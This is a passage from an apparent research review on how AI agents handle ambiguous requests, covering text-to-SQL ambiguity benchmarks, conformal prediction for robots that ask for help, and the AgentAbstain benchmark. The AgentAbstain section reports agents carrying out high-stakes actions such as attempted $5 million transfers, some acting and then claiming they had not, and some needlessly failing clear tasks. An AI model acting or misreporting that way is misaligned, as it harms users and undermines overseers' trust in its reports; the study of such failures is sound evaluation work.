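In a similar experiment on reviews of scientific papers, more accurate probabilities for the paper's score did not significantly change the quality of the reviews. Much of the benefit in that experiment may have come from the judge's ratings of quality rather than from weighing the possibilities.

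*R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023), an earlier system for suggesting code, comes closer to what an agent needs. It treats each sampled program as something the user may want to write, and estimates how useful a suggestion would be in each case. It can also mark parts of the suggestion as uncertain. In one version of the scoring, an unmarked piece of code earns 1 point if it is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. A marked piece earns 0.7 or loses 0.3, because the user will check it. Under this scoring, the system should leave a piece unmarked only if it is more than 70% likely to be right, mark it if the probability is between 30% and 70%, and omit it if the probability is below 30%. An agent could mark the uncertain steps of a plan in the same way and show the plan to the user before carrying it out.

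## Database requests: whether a model lists every reading

An agent can treat sampled programs as things the user may want, as R-U-SURE does, but this fails if the samples leave out what the user has in mind. Database questions are a good way to measure how often that happens, because a language model translates each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and researchers can run the query for each reading. Two readings differ in practice if their queries return different results.

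*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas". The price may apply to both kinds of business or only to the wellness programs. A query that filters both by price returns two names, while one that filters only the wellness programs returns six, because it includes all the day spas. Both queries run without an error, so a user who gets the wrong list sees no warning.

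### Two benchmarks of ambiguous questions

In *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called AmbiQT from Spider, a standard collection in which each question has one correct query. They kept the questions but changed the databases so that more than 3,000 questions each had two valid queries. Usually they replaced the name of a column or table with two synonyms, so that a request for student ids could mean an admission number or a roll number. In other cases they copied a column into a second table that a query could join to the first, or added a table of precomputed totals and averages.

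They then checked how often both queries appeared among a system's top five outputs. T5-3B is a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Spider. Nucleus sampling draws each token from the most probable tokens, which here together hold 90% of the probability.

| Source of ambiguity | ChatGPT | T5-3B, beam search | T5-3B, nucleus sampling | LogicalBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column names | 22.7% | 11.7% | 2.5% | 28.0% |
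| Table names | 37.3% | 21.9% | 7.1% | 42.6% |
| Joins | 15.6% | 27.8% | 1.7% | 59.4% |
| Precomputed values | 8.9% | 15.8% | 3.0% | 24.8% |

With beam search, T5-3B found at least one of the two queries for 58% to 87% of questions, depending on the type of ambiguity. The figures in the table are therefore low mostly because the model found one query but missed the other.

Bhaskar and colleagues propose LogicalBeam as a remedy. It first writes several outlines of the query without any names, varying the number of joins and selected columns. It then fills in each outline, considering alternatives only for table and column names. Considering more names raised the rate for column ambiguity from 16.1% to 28.0% but lowered the rate for precomputed values from 30.7% to 24.8%, perhaps because both kinds of variation must share five places. The method also requires its designers to know in advance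 where readings are likely to differ.

Saparina and Lapata (2024) object in *AMBROSIA* that duplicating names makes databases unrealistic. They generated 846 new databases in which ordinary wording is ambiguous, and had people write the questions and spell out the readings. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean a list for each gym or only the activities that all the gyms share.

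The best model tested, Llama 3 70B, found every reading for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions, although the prompt asked for all of them. GPT-4o did so for 0.4%. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised these figures to 3.7% and 4.5%. Llama 3's output also strongly favored certain readings. For requests like the one about day spas, 98% of its correct queries applied the condition to both items. Some of the failures came from poor SQL, since Llama 3 answered only 24% of the unambiguous versions of those requests correctly.

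### Why more samples can repeat one reading

Tripling the number of outputs on AmbiQT helped only slightly, except for table names, and a wider beam generally found both queries less often. The extra outputs tended to be minor variants of the top one. Sampling did even worse than beam search, because T5-3B's probabilities were so concentrated that many samples were identical. Translation models had the opposite problem, since 1,000 samples from them were often all different.

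Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested whether current models miss readings because they cannot write the query or because they do not mention the alternative. They wrote 204 sets of three requests. In each set, one request leaves a calculation open and the other two each specify one reading of it. For example, "average rental price per day" can be calculated in two ways. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the daily prices of $3 and $1 gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50.

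The prompt asked for any other supported reading. Among the sets for which a model answered both specific requests correctly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings of the open request in 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. When a model missed a reading, it could compute that reading if asked directly in 72% to 94% of cases, so most misses were failures to report a reading the model could handle.

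For 55 of the sets, Xu and colleagues also drew five SQL-only samples from each model. No model's samples included both readings in more than 14 sets. When Sonnet also had to explain its assumptions, a single response per set included both readings in 34. If the second reading made up the same share of samples in every set, a share of about 6% would produce 14 in 55. Yet two of the researchers had checked every set and judged that a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. An agent that used sample shares as probabilities would badly underestimate the probability of the second reading.

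Extra samples help more when each prompt asks for alternatives. On 90 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, Sonnet found every reading for 26 questions with one response to such a prompt and for 31 with three. GPT-6 Sol's count rose from 18 to 24.

Training on human preferences may contribute to the narrowness. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, argue that it moves a model's outputs towards what the average user wants, so the model may fail users who want something unusual. They did not measure this effect. Preference training cannot be the whole explanation, because T5-3B repeated itself after training only on questions with one correct query each.

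Benchmarks with a single reference answer also discourage alternative readings. Xu and colleagues found two valid readings for each of 79 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. Accepting either reading raised the four models' accuracy on those questions from 25% to 57%. One question was how many accounts made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference answer is 2,260 because it counts an account again for each transaction. Counting each account once gives 55. Training a model to match such references teaches it the annotators' habits of interpretation.

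### Writing out the readings first

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, had one model list the readings in plain language and another translate each reading into SQL. They trained a third model on examples from AmbiQT to add readings missing from the list. The table shows how often each method found every reading.

| Method | AmbiQT | AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Write SQL directly | 12.3% | 0.9% |
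| List readings, then write SQL | 26.0% | 16.9% |
| List readings, add missing ones, then write SQL | 53.2% | 18.8% |

The second and third methods used a larger, specialized model to write the SQL, so part of their advantage over the first may come from better code. The model that added readings helped much less on AMBROSIA, whose kinds of ambiguity differ from those in its training data. Even with readings written by people, the SQL model produced every correct query for only 49.0% of AMBROSIA questions. When the first model was asked to review its own list, it removed valid readings, so the share of AmbiQT questions with every reading found fell from 26.0% to 13.9%.

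*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) introduces IntentRL, which trains a model to list up to five readings and their answers in one response. During training, the model earns more reward for finding more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. On an unambiguous question, it loses reward for adding alternatives. Saparina and Lapata trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on AMBROSIA and tested them on both benchmarks. The table again shows how often each model found every reading.

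| Model | AMBROSIA | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, prompt only | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| 235 billion parameters, prompt only | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, trained to copy correct answers | 58.8% | 9.1% |
| 4 billion parameters, IntentRL | 74.1% | 49.1% |

GPT-5.4 found every reading for 16.0% of the AMBROSIA questions at its highest reasoning setting and 8.4% at its lowest. IntentRL has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on questions from the same benchmark, so its lead on AmbiQT is better evidence that its skill at finding every reading transfers.

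The mix of training questions greatly affected how often the model found every reading. IntentRL's training data had three ambiguous questions for every unambiguous one. With the original, mostly unambiguous mix, the model found every reading for only 9.2% of AMBROSIA questions. This is direct evidence that rewarding single correct answers can narrow a model's outputs, although the rewards were based on correct results, not human preferences.

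Recall, the share of valid readings that the model finds, is the more useful figure for an agent. If each valid reading is equally likely to be the intended one, recall is roughly the same as coverage. IntentRL's recall on ambiguous AMBROSIA questions was 82.4%, so a user's intended reading would be missing about 18% of the time, compared with about half the time for GPT-5.4. For the inbox agent, deletion stopped being the best choice once the chance of an unlisted reading exceeded about 1%.

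Yin and colleagues use two agents and no extra training. The first proposes the most likely reading. The second receives that reading and searches for a different one that the wording supports. It repeats the search until it finds no more or reaches the limit of five. The program then writes and runs a query for each reading and drops any reading whose result matches another's.

The tests used both ambiguous and unambiguous questions from AMBROSIA. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents found every reading for 75.8% of the questions, compared with 59.0% when a single prompt asked the same model for several queries. IntentRL did better, at 82.3%, but gave unwanted extra results for 76% of the questions, compared with 33% for the two agents. When the models were given only the database's structure, not its contents, the two agents found every reading for 70.1% of the questions and IntentRL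 for 66.4%.

The second agent also rates its confidence in each alternative. Yin and colleagues recommend a lower cut-off for this rating when missing an ambiguity is the worse error, because a needless alternative only means asking the user one more question. The case for a low cut-off is even stronger for an agent that can delete data.

Some of the extra results came from reasonable readings that the benchmark's list omits. For a question about venues that can accommodate 500 people, the reference query accepts only venues with a size of exactly 500. The two agents included larger venues, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

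Xu and colleagues' remedy, Decide-then-Answer, first asks the model whether the request is ambiguous. If it is, the model writes out each reading as a full request and answers each one in a separate call. With this method, Sonnet found every reading for 32 of the 90 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, only one more than with three ordinary responses. The larger benefit was fewer wrong answers to clear questions, for which the share of correct queries rose from 49.0% to 62.6%. GPT-6 Sol found every reading for 54 of the ambiguous questions when it listed readings without first checking for ambiguity, compared with 37 when it used Decide-then-Answer. However, only 43.7% of its queries for clear questions were correct without the check, compared with 66.7% with Decide-then-Answer.

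### Choosing a program by its result

An agent that has several programs can run them to see which ones do the same thing. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) applies MBR to sampled programs, with a loss based on their results. If the loss is 0 for two programs with the same result and 1 otherwise, MBR picks a program from the largest group that shares a result. Programs that are written differently but have the same effect then count together instead of splitting the vote. But this is the MAP rule applied to results, so it picks the most common result regardless of how much harm a mistake would cause.

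Suppose a user asks an agent to "remove inactive customers". Of 20 sampled programs, 17 would delete the 400 customers who have placed no order in the past year, and three would delete only the 30 of them who have closed their accounts. Choosing by result selects the larger deletion. The inbox losses assign 100 to deleting records the user wanted to keep, 5 to leaving records the user wanted gone and 4 to asking. If the sample shares are treated as probabilities, the expected loss is 0.15 × 100 = 15 for the larger deletion, 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 for the smaller one and 4 for asking, so the agent should ask. If the loss were the number of differing rows, the larger deletion would still have a lower expected loss than the smaller one, because the two differ by 370 customers whichever one the user wanted.

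Comparing results also takes more care when the programs change data. The agent can run both deletions on a copy of the database, or use read-only queries to list the rows each would remove. Two readings that remove the same rows today may remove different rows later, which matters if the user wants the deletion to run every night. For a single query, Yin and colleagues can safely drop a reading that gives the same result as another.

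### Running every reading or confirming first

Answering every reading of a question works because a read-only query doesn't change the database. A wrong figure can still mislead the user, but the user can ask again. In a simulation, Decide-then-Answer needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question, because the user often found the right answer already on the screen. An agent can't carry out every reading of a deletion request, so success on database questions shows that it can find alternative readings but doesn't show that it can act on them safely.

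In *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) studied requests to a calendar assistant, where programs may have lasting effects. They measured the model's confidence in a program by the lowest probability it gave to any of the program's tokens. They compared a confidence threshold with a system that paraphrases the program in ordinary language and asks the user to confirm it. They set the threshold at 0.40, which gave the best F-measure on a validation set of requests kept out of training.

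The user study used 100 requests from the same validation set for which the model's confidence was below 0.6. The model's programs were wrong for 67 of them. Three people judged each paraphrase, and the majority decided. In one version, the system wrote a new program from the accepted paraphrase, which can remove typing errors and odd phrasing.

| Method | Correct programs run | Wrong programs run |
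|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 33 | 67 |
| Run if confidence is at least 0.40 | 16 | 16 |
| Run if people accept the paraphrase | 31 | 37 |
| Run a new program from the accepted paraphrase | 40 | 28 |

The threshold prevented 76% of the wrong programs from running but also held up about half of the correct ones. Half of the programs it let through were wrong, which matches their confidence of between 0.40 and 0.60, so the scores seem well calibrated in this range and the threshold was low. The F-measure doesn't account for how much harm a wrong program does. With the inbox losses, an agent should delete without asking only if its confidence is above 0.96.

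Confirmation let through almost all the correct programs, but also more than half of the wrong ones. Compared with the threshold, writing a new program from the accepted paraphrase added 24 correct programs and 12 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong program does less than twice as much harm as a correct one does good, and the effort of confirming lowers that limit. Adding a calendar entry may meet this condition, but permanently deleting one may not. Participants in the study judged someone else's requests, so users who know what they meant might catch more mistakes.

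A paraphrase can also hide the detail that matters. In a second experiment, people chose from a list of up to ten paraphrases or rewrote the request. Apart from the seven requests they rewrote, their choices replaced five wrong programs with correct ones and four correct programs with wrong ones. Many of the paraphrases seemed to mean the same thing but came from subtly different programs. Yin and colleagues' clarifying questions include the results of each reading, such as two businesses or six. This may make the difference easier to see, but they did not test it with users. An agent about to delete customer records could also show how many records each reading would remove and some of the names.

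The agent also has to apply the user's answer correctly. After a user had chosen a reading, Xu and colleagues either rewrote the request or kept its original words and added the choice as one clause. Adding the clause gave the right result for 80.7% of readings, while two methods of rewriting scored 8.5 and 10.5 percentage points lower. The rewritten requests usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a join. If a deletion request lost a condition this way, the agent could delete records the user had never mentioned.

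## Robots that ask for help when several plans remain plausible

A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one has to choose between them, and the wrong choice could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should act and when it should ask. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. It does not need a loss table.

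### How KnowNo decides

A language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four different options for the next step. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. It then asks the model for the letter of the correct option and uses the probability of each letter as that option's score. Every option whose score reaches a threshold goes into the prediction set. If the set has exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person, who picks the right option, supplies the missing step if "not listed" is correct, or stops the robot if the right option isn't in the set.

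Scoring each plan by the probability of its letter works better than using the probability of the whole sentence, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length. When Ren and colleagues scored sentences, the robot asked for help on every task with a vague quantity, such as "a few blocks", compared with 79% of those tasks when they scored letters.

The threshold comes from past instructions with known answers, called the calibration set. Suppose a developer has 19 of them and wants the prediction set to contain the right option at least 80% of the time. The developer lists the score that the model gave the right option in each case. From the lowest up, the list begins 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41. With N past cases and an allowed error rate ε, the threshold is the score in position

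⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

counting down from the highest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is position 16 of 19, or the fourth lowest score, which is 0.30.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both pass the 0.30 threshold and the robot asks for help. If the scores are 0.72 and 0.20, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot goes ahead. If no option reaches 0.30, the robot also asks for help.

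If the new instruction comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its right option is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The set leaves that option out only if its score is one of the four lowest, which happens 20% of the time. This rate holds even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. But a poor model gives low scores to many right options, which lowers the threshold, enlarges the sets and makes the robot ask more often.

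### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that

P(the right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability covers both the random draw of the calibration set and the random draw of the new instruction. A developer who reuses one calibration set could have drawn an unlucky one. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter internal target, so that with 99% probability the calibration set is good enough to meet the stated rate on new instructions. For a stated rate of 85%, the internal target has to be about 89%. For tasks with several steps, they scored each past task by the lowest score of a right option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

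The guarantee holds on average over instructions like those in the calibration set, not for each one. If 15% of instructions are ambiguous, a robot could get all of them wrong and still meet an 85% target by getting the rest right.

It also doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. Suppose a robot asks for help on 67% of instructions and its set misses the right option for 13%. Its success rate is the same whether the misses occur when it acts alone or when it asks, but its error rate when acting alone is not. If all the misses occur when it acts alone, 13 of every 33 actions it takes alone are wrong, or 39%. If they all occur when it asks, a person stops the robot each time and none of the actions it takes alone are wrong.

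The guarantee covers task completion only if the text describes every relevant object, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and people answer correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticizes the last assumption because KnowNo does nothing to make its questions easy to answer. The assumption that the text describes every relevant object can also fail. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of ambiguous commands in three-dimensional scenes, notes that reasoning cannot make up for an object the vision system missed. For example, a robot that detects only one of two bowls has no reason to ask which one the user means.

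### Results in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. It asked for help on 18% of tasks when the instruction used an unusual word for an object, 69% when the position was vague and 79% when the quantity was vague.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of score until their total passes a chosen level. At some success rates, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set. Another alternative estimated the scores by running the model with 20 different prompts. In some cases none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so that option got a probability of zero. Small samples cause the same problem for MBR.

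Two of the three hardware tests compared KnowNo with other methods. In one, an arm sorted toy food by a person's likes and dislikes, with information about only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away items in an office kitchen. Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation, so the main comparison is in the last column.

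| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo, 75% target | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo, 85% target | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for choosing the right plan, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover failures in carrying out a plan. The robot also asked for help often, so much of the success came from the person. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 and tested the kitchen plans without a robot, the new model was biased towards options labelled D and E, whatever they contained. It still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but by asking for help 86%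 of the time.

### A larger set of kitchen tasks

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo and other methods on 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks. Each pair has a clear instruction, such as pouring coffee into a ceramic mug, and an ambiguous version that says only "a mug" when there are several. In 42% of the pairs, the choice is a matter of preference and the robot should ask. In another 42.5%, common sense settles the choice, and in 15.5% a safety rule does, such as using a microwave-safe plate. The scoring counts a question as a mistake in both of these groups.

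The comparison used 100 examples for calibration and 800 for testing, with a target of 80%. LofreeCP is a conformal method that scores options partly by how often they appear among the model's samples, so it doesn't need the model's own probabilities. With the Binary method, the model produces one plan and labels it "certain" or "uncertain". The table shows how often each method asked for help.

| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
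|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal robot | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |
| Binary, all models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of these methods asked for help noticeably more often when it should have. A fourth method, LAP, which adjusts KnowNo's scores to account for whether an action is possible and safe, also never asked with either GPT model.

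KnowNo should compensate for a weak model by asking for help more often, so it is odd that it didn't ask with the GPT models. The threshold for including an option did fall almost to zero, but Ivanova and colleagues suggest that these models gave nearly all the probability to one option, in which case even a very low threshold would include only that option. Their prompts also listed four options without "not listed", so no threshold could recover a right answer that the model had not written.

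Some of the results are hard to interpret. Ivanova and colleagues write that only LofreeCP distinguished more than 10% of the ambiguous tasks from their clear versions, but in their table KnowNo scores between 16% and 40% with the four main models. KnowNo also scores 27% with GPT-3.5, although it never asked for help with that model. The help rates are therefore better evidence than the other scores. On the original kitchen data, Ivanova and colleagues roughly reproduced KnowNo's performance, with a success rate of 79%. KnowNo may have done better there because the scenes have only three or four objects and the tasks take one step.

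### Asking fewer and better questions

A robot's help rate does not show whether its questions are good. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) describes a robot that is told to bring a soda and asks whether the user wants Coke, Sprite or an apple. Earlier tests would count this as a success because the options include the right drink. Liang and colleagues also measure how often a robot asks about a clear task, how often it is wrong when it acts alone, and how often its options include an unsafe one. KnowNo's guarantee does not cover how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. Their method shows the model three similar past tasks, with explanations of which options were valid, before it scores the new options. They report that this gave tighter prediction sets and fewer unnecessary questions at the same guaranteed success rate.

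*CoFineLLM* (2025) goes further and trains the model to produce smaller sets, which also reduced the number of questions.

A robot can also ask fewer questions by ignoring differences that don't affect its action. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that lists what the person may want and works out the best action for each possibility. If "vegetables" and "produce" go in the same bin, the robot doesn't ask which category the person meant. Users can also set separate limits on several risks, such as the chance that the robot fails and the chance that it asks for help. The method needed 5% to 30% less help than the alternatives. It is closer to MBR because it compares actions as well as interpretations.

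### The same question for a soda and a contract

A robot using KnowNo decides whether to ask for help based on how well each option scores, without considering how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a user asks for a soda. The robot scores one can 0.55 and another 0.35, and it asks which to bring because both are above the threshold. Later the user tells it to shred the old contract, and it scores one document 0.72 and another 0.20. It shreds the first without asking because only that score is above the threshold.

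MBR would do the opposite in both cases. Treat the scores as probabilities, and let the loss be 4 for asking, 5 for bringing the wrong can and 100 for shredding the wrong contract. Bringing the more likely can has an expected loss of 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, which is less than 4, so the robot should bring it. Shredding the more likely contract has an expected loss of 0.28 × 100 = 28, which is more than 4, so the robot should ask.

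A lower ε would eventually make KnowNo ask about the contract, but it would also make it ask more questions about sodas. The developer could set a stricter threshold for actions that the robot can't undo. That would require a separate calibration set for those actions, and the developer would have to judge which actions belong in it, a judgment that is already part of a loss table.

### Limiting the average loss

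Conformal risk control takes the size of the loss into account. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the limit on how often the set misses the right answer with a limit α on the average loss. Let λ control how many options the set includes, let R(λ) be the average loss over n calibration cases and let B be the largest possible loss. The method uses the smallest λ for which

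(n / (n + 1)) R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

This treats the next case as if it will have the largest possible loss. If every miss has a loss of 1, the rule becomes ordinary conformal prediction. With 19 cases and a limit of 0.2, it allows three misses, the same number as the threshold of 0.30. In a medical test with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the method missed 9.87% of the area of gut growths on average.

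For an agent, the loss could be zero if the set of readings contains what the user meant, and otherwise equal to the harm of overlooking that reading. *CHOIR* (2026) uses a loss of this kind to predict injuries in road crashes. Its weights come from a US government scale of crash costs, so missing a fatal injury counts for more than missing a minor one.

Limiting rare, severe harm requires a lot of data. Suppose the largest possible loss is 100 and the developer wants an average of at most 1. Multiplying the condition by n + 1 shows that the total loss in the calibration set plus 100 can't exceed n + 1. With 400 cases, the total can be at most 301, which allows three accidents with a loss of 100 each. With fewer than 99 cases, no setting qualifies and the agent has to use the most cautious one. If the largest possible loss is 1,000, the developer needs at least 999 cases, and with exactly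 999, none of them can have any loss. The guarantee doesn't cover harm with no upper limit.

The new cases must also resemble the old ones, and a low average loss can still include a few disasters, which tail-sensitive rules are meant to address. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, cites work that defines risk separately for each action taken. An agent could use this approach to track losses from deletions separately from those of harmless actions.

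The loss must also never rise as the set grows. Harm from overlooked readings meets this condition, but the loss from asking questions doesn't, because larger sets lead to more questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They fix this by counting each case at the highest loss it would have under the current setting or any more cautious one. If the most cautious setting always asks and a question has a loss of 4, every case then counts for at least 4, so the agent can't meet any limit below that. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to methods whose chosen setting changes little when one case is added or removed. It is simpler for an agent to limit the harm and then ask as few questions as that limit permits, whereas MBR weighs harm and questions against each other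 directly.

### In defence of the simpler rule

KnowNo's developer has to choose only the acceptable failure rate, while MBR needs a loss for every combination of action and reading. KnowNo also doesn't depend on calibrated probabilities, but it does need labelled data. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 examples, which took an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. Derner used a similar number, 432, to fit calibrated probabilities for the robot loss matrix.

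Derner compared the two kinds of rule on written instructions, using three small 2026 models, each with and without a reasoning step. Derner did all the fitting on household instructions, which include pairs from AmbiK, and then applied the results unchanged to two new robot settings and to TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. Derner estimated probabilities either from a vote over ten samples or from that vote combined with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. The table shows the average loss per instruction, where 1 is the loss from a needless question.

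| Probability estimate | Rule | Household | New robot settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | MBR | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Vote | Conformal-style set | 0.392 | 0.053 | 0.106 |
| Vote and ratings | MBR | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Vote and ratings | Conformal-style set | 0.381 | 0.059 | 0.114 |

With the better estimate, MBR had a clear advantage on household instructions and almost none elsewhere. With the vote alone, its loss outside the household data was about twice that of the set rule. The scoring favours MBR because it uses the same loss matrix that MBR minimizes, which makes MBR's failure with the vote more significant.

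The failure came from a small calibration error. Even when all ten samples label an instruction clear, the estimate leaves some probability for the other conditions. MBR acts only if the estimated probability of "clear" is above about 89.3%. For the Gemma 4 model without reasoning, the fitted estimate after a unanimous vote was about 88.6%, so the robot asked about every clear instruction. In the new settings, all 42 of this model's unanimous "clear" votes were right. If the fitting procedure had chosen a value one step lower, the estimate would have been about 89.7%, and the average loss in the new settings would have fallen from 0.271 to 0.039.

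These tests provide little evidence about severe harm. Neither Derner's main MBR method nor a standard conformal rule on the vote would have carried out any of the 142 unsafe instructions, so the two did not differ on the error where MBR should help most. The robots also never executed their plans.

A developer can combine the two approaches by using conformal prediction to produce a set of plausible readings, then choosing the action with the smallest maximum loss over that set. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* cites a related method that optimizes the set and the action together. In the inbox example, if the set contains deleting and archiving, the maximum loss is 100 for deleting, 5 for archiving and 4 for asking, so the agent asks. If the set contains the user's meaning for 99% of requests, the loss exceeds the calculated maximum for at most 1% of them. The combined approach needs a loss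 table but no calibrated probabilities. It doesn't limit the loss in the remaining 1%, so an agent that can permanently delete mail would need a very small ε and therefore a large calibration set.

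## Tool-using agents: when to act, ask or stop

The robots in the KnowNo experiments asked for help before carrying out a step. An agent that books travel or manages files may discover a problem only after several steps, when it has already done something it can't undo. Liu and colleagues' AgentAbstain benchmark measures whether such agents stop in time.

### How often agents fail to stop

AgentAbstain has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is clear, and the agent should complete it. The other has a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data that means the agent should stop. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document, but the official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

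The benchmark covers eight reasons to stop, including an ambiguous action and a high-stakes action with disproportionate consequences. In both cases the agent succeeds if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. If the task involves changing something, a program also checks the log to confirm that the agent did not make the change. The agent fails if it stops silently or acts while expressing doubts.

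Liu and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger models now exist. The last two columns of the table show how often each model got both tasks in a pair right.

| Model | Completed clear tasks | Stopped when it should | Both right, ambiguous | Both right, high-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 50.0% | 48.1% |
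| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 39% | 36% |

Each reason to stop has only 30 to 39 pairs, so one pair changes a score in the last two columns by about 3 points. On average, when a model completed the clear task in a pair, it stopped on the ambiguous version 48% of the time and on the high-stakes version 52% of the time.

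The benchmark has no separate rate for needless stopping. Models failed an average of 19.4% of the clear tasks, but that includes tasks they attempted but did badly, so the average rate of needless stopping is at most 19.4%.

The failures to stop also differ in how much harm they do. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it did not take the harmful action but gave no explanation. In 19.7%, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong, and in another 2.6%, it acted and then claimed that it had not. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

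An agent that weighed consequences should be more careful about changing data than about writing a report. But the models stopped correctly less often on tasks that involved a change (58.5%) than on tasks that required only information (61.8%). The comparison is rough, because a wrong report can also do harm, but it suggests that these agents treat most mistakes as equally bad, as under the MAP rule.

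Better lists of an instruction's possible readings would not prevent many of these failures. Some problems appeared only while the agent was working, such as a tool that failed or two records that disagreed. In 74% of failures of this kind, the agent carried on after receiving the warning sign in a tool's output. A model's skill at the task did not help either. Within each model, success on the clear version of a task had almost no correlation with success on its paired version, and the slight correlation tended to be negative.

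### When ambiguity is no reason to ask

AgentAbstain counts every ambiguous request as a reason to stop, even though some ambiguity does not affect what the agent should do. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize such cases. In one example, a group choosing an apartment has not said which of two features it prefers. If the same apartment is best either way, the agent should choose it without asking.

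Their rule starts from the set of preferences that are consistent with what the group has said. For each possible preference p, let Γ(p) be the set of actions that would be acceptable if p were the true one. The agent should act if some action belongs to all of these sets, that is, if

⋂ₚ Γ(p) ≠ ∅

If each possible preference has an acceptable action but no single action suits them all, the agent should ask the question that would determine which action to take. If no action satisfies the constraints, asking about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints, such as a higher budget. Li and colleagues apply the same test when the uncertainty is about the group's overall goal.

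The paper introduces 4,320 tasks about choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people. Half called for action and half for a question or a change to the constraints. Exact algorithms computed the right response to each task.

GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response on 92.6% of the tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. Its error rate was about 14% on the tasks that called for action and less than 1% on the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet's error rates were about 22% and 4%.

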